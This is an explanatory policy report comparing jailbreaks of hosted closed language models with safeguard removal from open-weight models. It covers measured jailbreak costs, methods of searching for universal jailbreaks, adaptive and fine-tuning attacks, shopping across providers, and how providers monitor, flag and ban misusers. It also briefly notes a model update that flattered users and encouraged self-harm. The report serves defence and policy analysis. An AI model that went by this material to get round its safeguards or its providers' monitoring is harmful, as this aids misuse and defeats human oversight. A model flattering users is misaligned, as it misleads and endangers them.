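# Jailbreaking hosted closed models compared with tampering with open-weight models

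## Hosted models, open weights and the two routes to misuse

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers usually train them to refuse help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. People who want that help anyway have two main routes. They can jailbreak a strong model that a company runs on its own servers, which means giving it an input that gets it to answer when it should refuse. Or they can download a model, usually a somewhat weaker one, and tamper with it until it no longer refuses.

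Comparing the two routes helps governments and developers judge whether to release a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "marginal risk" as one way to judge such a release: how far it raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This depends partly on how well hosted models are protected. A release adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help easily by jailbreaking a hosted model, but it may add a lot if the hosted model's safeguards mostly hold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

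### Two ways to offer a model

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users type into an app, or send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and see only the output. With an open-weight model, the developer puts the weights online, and anyone can download, run and change them. Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" for these models, which are often called "open source", because most of their developers release neither their training data nor their training code.

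The best-known hosted models of late 2026 come from three American companies. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. All six were released within ten days that November, and none can be downloaded. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the lead becomes a tie at a more reasonable setting.

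The leading open-weight example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. API customers could use it from 23 October, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the weights followed in early November on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company claims that the model matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models on tests of coding, knowledge and independent work. A developer's own comparison deserves some caution, and in February Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models somewhat less than a year behind the leading proprietary ones. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, Chinese laboratories led the open-weight field for most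 of the year, before the American companies Nvidia and Reflection released their own models.

The line between hosted and open-weight models is not always clear. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own app and API, and customers who use it that way are using a hosted model, with whatever filters and logs Moonshot chooses to run. The model is still open because people can also use it without going through Moonshot. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on examples of the customer's choosing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers successfully attacked models through these fine-tuning services. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, therefore oversimplifies a little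 when it lists "non-modifiable" among the safety advantages of closed models. Thieves could also turn a hosted model into an open one by stealing its weights, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case.

### The layers around a hosted model

Providers stack several safeguards, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. The innermost is refusal training. After a model's main training on text, the developer trains it further to decline harmful requests. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks themselves and teach the model to withstand them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers tend to stay ahead. Testers have found some jailbreak for every hosted model they have examined closely.

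Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen a model's requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version of Fable, describes classifiers that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier triggers, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead of Fable, and the user is notified. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad, so most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model even if they were harmless. Even so, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a classifier.

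By November the company had narrowed them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and about 40% for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. An attacker whom the classifier stops can still talk to the fallback, a less capable hosted model with its own safeguards, so a block lowers the quality of the help available but does not end the conversation.

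The next layer is monitoring and vetting customers. Every request passes through the provider's servers, where staff and automated systems can record it, look for suspicious patterns and close the account. Some providers also check who a customer is before selling access, a practice banks call "know your customer". For Fable, Mythos and future models at their level, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says this is because some attacks only become visible across many requests, each of which may look harmless.

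Providers make users apply for access to the riskiest abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards and is available to organisations that apply through one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or for the life sciences. Large business customers can also use Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the cybersecurity programme. OpenAI has a similar system, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

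Finally, because the provider of a hosted model holds the weights, it can repair the model or switch it off. On 12 June 2026, days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both because of a US government export-control directive. An attacker with a working jailbreak for Fable 5 would have lost access along with everyone else.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks altogether, so it aims to make the most powerful ones require enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. On this view, the classifiers serve partly to give monitoring more time to detect an attack, since an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves a record of each one.

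### What a download leaves in place

Most of these layers depend on the provider standing between the user and the model, which it no longer does once the user has downloaded the model. Casper and colleagues think it worthwhile for developers to publish classifiers with an open-weight model, but they also say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. The provider also can't centrally monitor use or check users' identities. A verification programme like the one for Mythos has no purpose once anyone can download the same model. Kimi's licence imposes two conditions, but according to Metro Libre they concern companies with large revenues or user numbers, and the licence otherwise allows people to modify and redistribute the model.

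A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Websites such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but removal does much less to stop people who are prepared to look for another copy.

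A company that offers Kimi as a cloud service can keep logs and apply filters, so only attackers who run the open model themselves avoid monitoring completely. How many attackers could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is a separate question, and for the largest models, running the model may be the harder part of misusing it.

Refusal training is stored in the weights, so a downloaded model keeps it until somebody undoes it. The Counterfactual describes it as a thin layer of behaviour on top of the model's knowledge, because the training teaches the model to decline without removing what it knows about viruses or software flaws. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough further training on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious.

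Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the safeguard most likely to last, and developers can use it for both hosted and open models. Users cannot extract knowledge that a model never acquired, though they can try to teach it afterwards or supply the information in the prompt. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model solved 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction, according to company figures reported by Metro Libre. It was weaker but kept most of its ability. Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another in which it did not work for gpt-oss. They leave open whether it can work for hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

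### Jailbreaking and tampering

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked, without any change to the weights. The Counterfactual notes in a footnote that jailbreaking circumvents safeguards but does not remove them. A method that worked once may therefore fail on a different request, or on the same request after the provider has updated its classifier.

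Some jailbreaks work for only one question or have to be adjusted each time. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks, so an attacker has to find it only once. Anthropic defines the term more strictly, as a jailbreak that lets the user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. A company using Anthropic's definition could therefore announce that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, even if a known method works on most harmful requests in a domain.

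Tampering means changing an open-weight model's parameters or internal workings so that its safeguards no longer work. The altered copy stays changed, and no provider can patch it. People can also jailbreak open-weight models, which may be enough for an attacker with a modest request.

In their report, Bengio and colleagues find that both hosted closed models and open-weight models can have safeguards against harmful requests, but that those of open-weight models are much easier to remove. Attackers can fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose, delete the parts of the code that prevent such uses, or reverse the earlier safety training. The report is the closest thing the field has to an official consensus, since more than 100 experts contributed and over 30 countries and international organisations sent nominees to its advisory panel.

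They then add that "many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards", and that the concern is with highly motivated attackers. They cite no study for this. The point about incentive seems right, because most people who download a model have no use for its dangerous knowledge. The point about skill is weaker, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards for everybody else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and The Counterfactual notes that such versions are free to download. A user without skill therefore doesn't need to remove anything, but still has to get the model running and know what to ask it.

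### What to compare, and for whom

The two routes can be compared by the money and time they take, their reliability and their detection risk. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.2 for $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a word or part of one), but finding a jailbreak takes extra work. Kimi's weights are free, but the attacker has to pay for computers to run them. Reliability is how often a route produces the help the attacker wanted, and whether it will still do so next week. Detection risk is the chance that somebody notices and identifies the attacker, before or after the harm.

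Delivered capability is what a model can do for an attacker once it has been jailbroken or tampered with, which may be less than it does for an honest user. A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, a loss called the jailbreak tax, and careless tampering can also damage a model. The advertised capability of a hosted model is therefore only an upper limit on what a jailbreak yields.

These four weigh differently on different people. Bengio and colleagues, discussing who might try to steal model weights, mention a range from amateur hackers to nation-states, and four types cover most of that range:

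- An individual without technical skill can use a chatbot and follow instructions, but cannot program or set up a large model, and depends on what other people have made easy.
- A skilled individual or small group can write software, run and modify models, and spend weeks on a problem, usually with little money.
- An organised criminal business works for profit. It can hire skill and buy access or tools, and it needs a method that keeps working, because an interruption costs it income.
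- A state-backed team has specialists, time and its own computers or the money to rent them, and may care more about secrecy than about price.

The types describe means, not aims. A lone individual may want to cause far more harm than a criminal business that only wants money, and the business can considerably increase that person's means by selling them a finished tool.

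## The time and money it takes to jailbreak a hosted model

Access to a hosted model is cheap, so most of the time and money needed to misuse one goes into finding a jailbreak that works. Some testers measure the hours an expert needs to find one, and others measure the dollars spent on API requests during the search. Both measures vary enormously between models, and a model that is hard to jailbreak for one kind of harm may be easy to jailbreak for another.

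### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023, partly by attacking their safeguards in partnership with the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the later one, experts worked for more than seven hours and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well on requests for help with biological misuse, but the later one took roughly 40 times as long.

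That improvement did not extend to all hosted models, or to all requests on the same model. In another comparison, AISI's experts attacked one model and needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to find one for other harms. They also attacked two recent models from different providers for biological misuse, and one took about 30 minutes and the other about five hours.

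AISI gives several reasons for this unevenness. Providers build some defences against only one kind of harm, so a classifier that detects requests about biological weapons doesn't block requests about fraud. Subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend because the provider can block more without turning away legitimate users. Protection can also vary within a subject, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

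AISI found little sign that stronger models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into building and testing them.

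Expert hours are a rough measure of the effort a jailbreak takes. They exclude the years the expert spent learning how models fail, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer for a similar attack. They also don't measure how long the jailbreak keeps working, which may matter more than the time spent finding it to someone who plans to use the model for months. Because AISI worked with the companies, its hours probably include little of the time a real attacker loses when a provider closes an account. AISI stops counting when the model complies, but it cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk because the information could be wrong or useless to a novice. Each comparison also involves only two results, and a lucky first idea could change either considerably.

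Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a more recent covert test of consumer chatbots by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Its investigators tried Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most widely used chatbots as of April 2026. All four refused at first, but each produced what the GAO considered a viable attack plan in under 12 hours. The GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, and the versions it tested are now out of date. It also set each chatbot a single task, which is easier than finding a universal jailbreak but may be enough for an attacker with one plan in mind.

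### How FAR.AI put a price on a jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the cost of jailbreaking in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four flagship hosted models between late June and mid-July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI).

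The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests for information with little or no legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical and had an obviously harmful purpose.

The team then assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from known building blocks. Software combined the blocks at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500. Trying every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened them in three rounds. In the first, it tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. It then tried these on 24 new requests with the same pass mark. Finally, it tried the remaining candidates on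 all 72 requests in the domain and counted any that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

Automated evaluators judged whether each attempt had worked by checking that the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content that FAR.AI expected in a full answer. They did not check whether the answer was accurate. FAR.AI compared their results with human judgements of 600 responses. The evaluators counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than FAR.AI's count.

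### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated its headline prices by dividing the money it spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Grok 4.5 came to about $58 per jailbreak and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about $278. Grok's price was $24 for cyberattacks, its weakest domain. The team found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for these two models and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

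An average like this can understate what a real attacker would pay, because the attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of the hundreds may be near-copies of each other. FAR.AI therefore estimated the cost of finding a single universal jailbreak. It assumed that the attacker tries candidates in random order, drops weak ones early and pays for a full test only for promising ones. The estimate multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of candidates the attacker has to try and the number of attempts on each, with a correction for near-copies.

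| Model | Average spent per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, all domains except biology | Estimated cost of finding one, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 | $102 to $206 | above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 | $307 to $581 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

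On this estimate, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons requests costs about $102 on Grok 4.5 and at least 139 times as much on Fable 5. A less careful attacker who gave every candidate the full test would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok, and between about $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

FAR.AI's detailed estimates list no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, although FAR.AI wrote in its announcement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". Filters in front of the models may explain much of the lack of a universal biology jailbreak. When FAR.AI sent its requests without a jailbreak, Google's and SpaceXAI's systems rejected more than 80% of the biology requests, but none of the cyberattack requests, before the model had produced anything. Anthropic's system rejected every request in all five domains.

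Evaluator error may also be part of the explanation, because the evaluators missed a third of the real successes in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The study does not establish that Grok's and Gemini's biology safeguards are as strong as Fable's.

FAR.AI tried 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on each of Fable 5 and Sol, and none passed. If more than about 0.2% of such candidates worked, the chance of 1,500 failures in a row would have been less than 5%. (This is the rule of three, which puts the limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of tries.) An attacker who searched the same way should therefore expect to try at least 500 candidates, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200. That figure is a statistical lower bound, not an amount anyone has paid to jailbreak either model. The bound is the same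 for both models, so it can't show which is stronger, and it doesn't apply to attackers who use a different method.

These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tooling, including the software that combines the building blocks and the evaluators that recognise a success. FAR.AI treats the figures as a way to compare models, not as market prices. Without the tooling, an attacker would have to spend time building a substitute. Recognising a success may be especially hard for someone who lacks the expertise to tell a useful answer from one that merely sounds right. Skill makes jailbreaking easier, and for some models expert knowledge raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

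Some harmful answers take almost no time or money to get. Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once in ten tries each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with one, and Fable 5 with none.

### Adaptive attacks and newer models

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, chosen in advance, and left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks cost more because each one requires its own search against the live model, but they can work on models that resist fixed attacks. A more persistent tester might therefore have jailbroken Fable 5 and Sol.

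Cisco compared single prompts with adaptive attacks on 15 hosted models, all older than the newest models in FAR.AI's test. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded between about 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Only a few percent of single prompts succeeded against Anthropic's models, compared with 11% to 16% of adaptive attacks. The success rate rose from a few percent with single prompts to nearly 25% with adaptive attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

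The ranking of the models changed too. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but better than any other model against adaptive attacks. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst result, an attack success rate of 88%, but that rate fell by more than 40 points when Cisco turned on the model's reasoning mode. The same model can therefore be much easier or harder to jailbreak depending on how a customer runs it.

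Cisco's percentages measure how often individual attacks succeed, while FAR.AI's prices are for universal jailbreaks, so the two are not directly comparable. An 11% success rate may be enough for someone who wants one answer and can keep trying, but it is much less useful to a criminal business that needs a reliable tool.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, covers models that came out after July. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need an average of about 70 attempts to get one chemical weapons answer from Astra and about 18 to get one from Neon. Real attempts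 are not independent, because skilled attackers learn from their failures and unskilled ones may repeat them.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions with prize money. In the tracker's latest figures, 1,179 of 4,508 participants got past a model's safeguards at least once. About three-quarters never succeeded, even though they presumably had some interest in the subject. This supports AISI's view that how long experts take is a poor guide to what a novice can do.

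Grok may also have improved since FAR.AI's test. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's index, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models. The $58 figure may therefore no longer apply, although the index measures something different from FAR.AI's prices and does not prove that Grok has become expensive to jailbreak. FAR.AI argued in July that every weakness it found was of a known type that other companies already defended against.

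### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one of the best-documented defences of this kind. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is acceptable. For the first version, published in early 2025, red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

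That prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a more lenient version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by about 24%.

The second generation followed in January 2026. It judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of live traffic, and Anthropic reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks over 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Those hours are the total for all testers, so they can't be compared directly with the seven hours AISI's experts took to break another system. Researchers have since built automated attacks that get past classifiers in deployed systems.

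The refusal rate matters because a provider can make almost any classifier stricter if it is willing to block more harmless requests. Fable 5's deliberately broad classifiers were triggered in as many as 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%. Still, it suggests that some of Fable 5's resistance in FAR.AI's test came from classifiers that also blocked harmless questions. FAR.AI's July result cannot show whether Fable 5.2's narrower classifiers are equally hard to get past.

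### Shopping for the weakest provider

Anthropic's classifiers protect only Anthropic's models, and FAR.AI expects an attacker who is refused by one provider to try several others. If the attacker doesn't mind which model answers, the cost of a jailbreak is therefore the cost of jailbreaking whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to break. Among the four models FAR.AI tested in July, that was a few hundred dollars at most in every domain except biology, regardless of how much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on their own safeguards.

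Other models may be even cheaper to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China that people can use through an API. Low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, including biological threats. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged, so an attacker did not need to search for a new one. Someone who uses the API gets the weak safeguards of an open-weight model without needing powerful computers, but the company that runs the API can still keep a record of their use.

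An attacker who wants a cheap jailbreak does not necessarily have to use a much weaker model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their companies' flagships when FAR.AI tested them, and AISI found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Choosing among models helps less when the task is so difficult that only one or two can do it. If those models are also the best protected, the attacker has to pay the higher price or use a less capable model.

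An attacker who tries models from several providers risks detection, because each failed attempt leaves a trace with another company. FAR.AI describes a race in which the attacker may find a vulnerable model, give up and try something less severe, or attract the attention of security staff. Providers that mostly monitor their own traffic may see only a small part of that search.

Better safeguards at a single provider keep attackers from misusing that provider's model, which matters a great deal if it is the most capable one available. They do less to reduce overall misuse while a comparable model remains easy to jailbreak. To address this, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all the leading developers, made up of defences that some of them already use.

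### The objection from fine-tuning services

Where a provider sells fine-tuning, attackers can also try to get past a hosted model's safeguards by training it further, which may weaken its refusals. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that its researchers could remove safeguards from proprietary models this way, as well as from open-weight ones. AISI also warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix. If an attacker can buy a training job that removes the refusals, the time and money needed to find a jailbreak may matter little, and hosted models begin to resemble open-weight ones.

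Providers can screen fine-tuning jobs because the training runs on their servers. They can inspect the examples, reject the job, or test the finished model before the customer gets to use it. They can also keep using their classifiers with the altered model, or decline to sell fine-tuning for their most capable models.

The strength of this reply depends on how well the screening works. FAR.AI and others have carried out successful attacks, so providers' checks have failed at least some of the time. But those attacks don't show how often a malicious customer would get through today, or whether the altered model would also get past separate classifiers.

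The objection applies most to a provider that sells fine-tuning for a powerful model, checks the jobs lightly and relies mainly on refusal training. That provider's safeguards may be little harder to remove than those of an open-weight model. Even then, the altered model stays on the provider's servers, and the attacker loses access to it if the provider deletes it or closes the account.

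## How providers detect and ban misusers

To find accounts to ban, OpenAI and Anthropic use automated systems to flag possible misuse, and people review only what is flagged because there are too many conversations to read. Most of what is known about this process comes from the companies' own policies and system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. These documents describe how detection is supposed to work but contain little information about how often it succeeds.

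### From a flag to a ban

When a user asks for help with a dangerous virus, the first check takes place while the model is still answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If they find any, the system holds the answer back while a separate check runs. The user gets the answer after a pause if it passes, and nothing if it fails. In its guide for developers, OpenAI treats this kind of delay as a mild first step.

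OpenAI began sorting API requests by risk when it released GPT-5 in 2025. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for that level of risk as a precaution.

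Many API customers are companies that build apps for other people, so one person's misuse could make everyone who uses an app lose access. OpenAI recommends that developers include a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each end user, with each request so that OpenAI can block only the misuser. The developer still has to stop that person from signing up again.

Providers look at the whole account because they expect serious misuse to take time. According to *Risky Business*, by the nuclear and biological threat nonprofit NTI, OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of work with an AI system, so it concentrated on patterns of prolonged misuse. In the Astra system card, OpenAI likewise worries less about a single answer that slips past one safeguard, because an attacker would probably need repeated help with problems along the way. This reasoning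 is plausible for a long laboratory project but less reassuring for simpler crimes, given that the GAO's investigators got an attack plan out of each chatbot in under 12 hours.

The next step is human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to detect and stop new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI tells the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but most cases involve only the company and the user.

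Providers also have measures short of a ban. When OpenAI considers an account higher-risk, it can make Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and its monitors process more context. Anthropic's usage policy of 12 November 2026 adds warnings to the company's list of possible responses, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

### What each kind of access reveals about the user

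A ban is more effective when the provider knows whom it is banning. A free consumer account may give the provider little more than contact details and technical data such as an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. A paid plan adds a payment record. OpenAI holds account details, billing information and usage statistics for API customers, and treats these separately from the content of conversations.

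OpenAI has also required organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models through the API. In its commentary on the announcement, *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the analyst firm Forrester expected that developers would have to show government photo ID and prove their link to the organisation.

When a provider sells access to a business, it knows the company well but may know little about the individual users. The employer or app developer has that information, so the provider may need that company's help to trace a misuser.

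Providers learn the most about users who seek verified access to restricted features. Individuals who want OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. They also need a physical security key to log in, and members without one return to standard access. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to comply, and it admits organisations through a separate process. The programme began in February with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. OpenAI has a separate programme for the life sciences.

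The model will do much more for users who pass these checks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit (code that proves a software flaw is usable) under its ordinary safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for defenders. A verified user therefore has much more to lose from a ban than someone with a free account, and is also much easier to find. This holds only while the verified person is the one using the account, and OpenAI plans for the risk of compromised accounts.

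### How long providers keep conversations

When a provider discovers a new kind of misuse, it can look for earlier cases only in the conversations it has kept. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a consumer user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. If an automated system has flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect API abuse for up to 30 days by default. US agencies can also ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, although Anthropic notes that such a request alone does not require it to disclose the data.

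Some business contracts include zero data retention, so the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they handle other people's confidential information. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had the option, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Under zero data retention, classifiers can still check each request as it passes through, but the provider has no stored conversations to compare.

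Anthropic considered this too risky for its strongest models and introduced the 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos in June. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

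OpenAI tried to get the same benefit without keeping the data itself. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as rivals on this point. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which keeps conversations in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated systems compare related conversations and send OpenAI the type and severity of any problem, but not the text. OpenAI can still act against the account using this information.

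Anthropic moved in a similar direction in September, when *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage and sends flags to the customer's staff. During the rollout, eligible companies can use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications, an exception to the 30-day rule. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to these companies, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

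Sending flags to the customer should work well against a dishonest employee or a thief using a stolen key, because the customer wants to catch them. It would work badly if the customer were the misuser, so its success depends heavily on how carefully providers choose who is eligible. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by allowing itself to end zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff can then read the content that classifiers flag.

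### Base rates and false flags

Serious misusers are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is a misuser, and that a monitor catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are assumptions, since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's enforcement pages give a catch rate. A service with 10 million users would then have 100 misusers. The monitor would flag 90 of them, along with about 10,000 innocent people:

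False flags per true flag = (0.99999 × 0.001) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9) ≈ 111

If the provider banned everyone the monitor flagged, about 99% of the banned users would be innocent, so it needs human reviewers. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the flags would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they correctly cleared 99% of the innocent users and confirmed 90% of the misusers, the provider would ban 81 misusers and about 100 innocent people.

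The provider could also raise the monitor's threshold. Suppose this cut false flags to 0.01% of innocent users but also cut the catch rate to 60%. Reviewers would see only about 17 false flags for each true one, but the monitor would miss 40 misusers instead of 10. Reviewers cannot make up for these misses if they see only what the monitor flags, which is how OpenAI says its expert review of child sexual abuse works. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* mentions user reports as another way for cases to reach the company.

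A provider can also wait for a second flag before acting. If the monitor checked every user in two separate weeks and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 of the 100 misusers both times but only about 10 innocent people. This helps explain why OpenAI's API rules concern organisations that repeatedly reach the high risk levels. In practice the errors are not independent, because a virologist who triggers the monitor this week will probably do so again next week. Verified access programmes give the provider a reason to treat such people differently.

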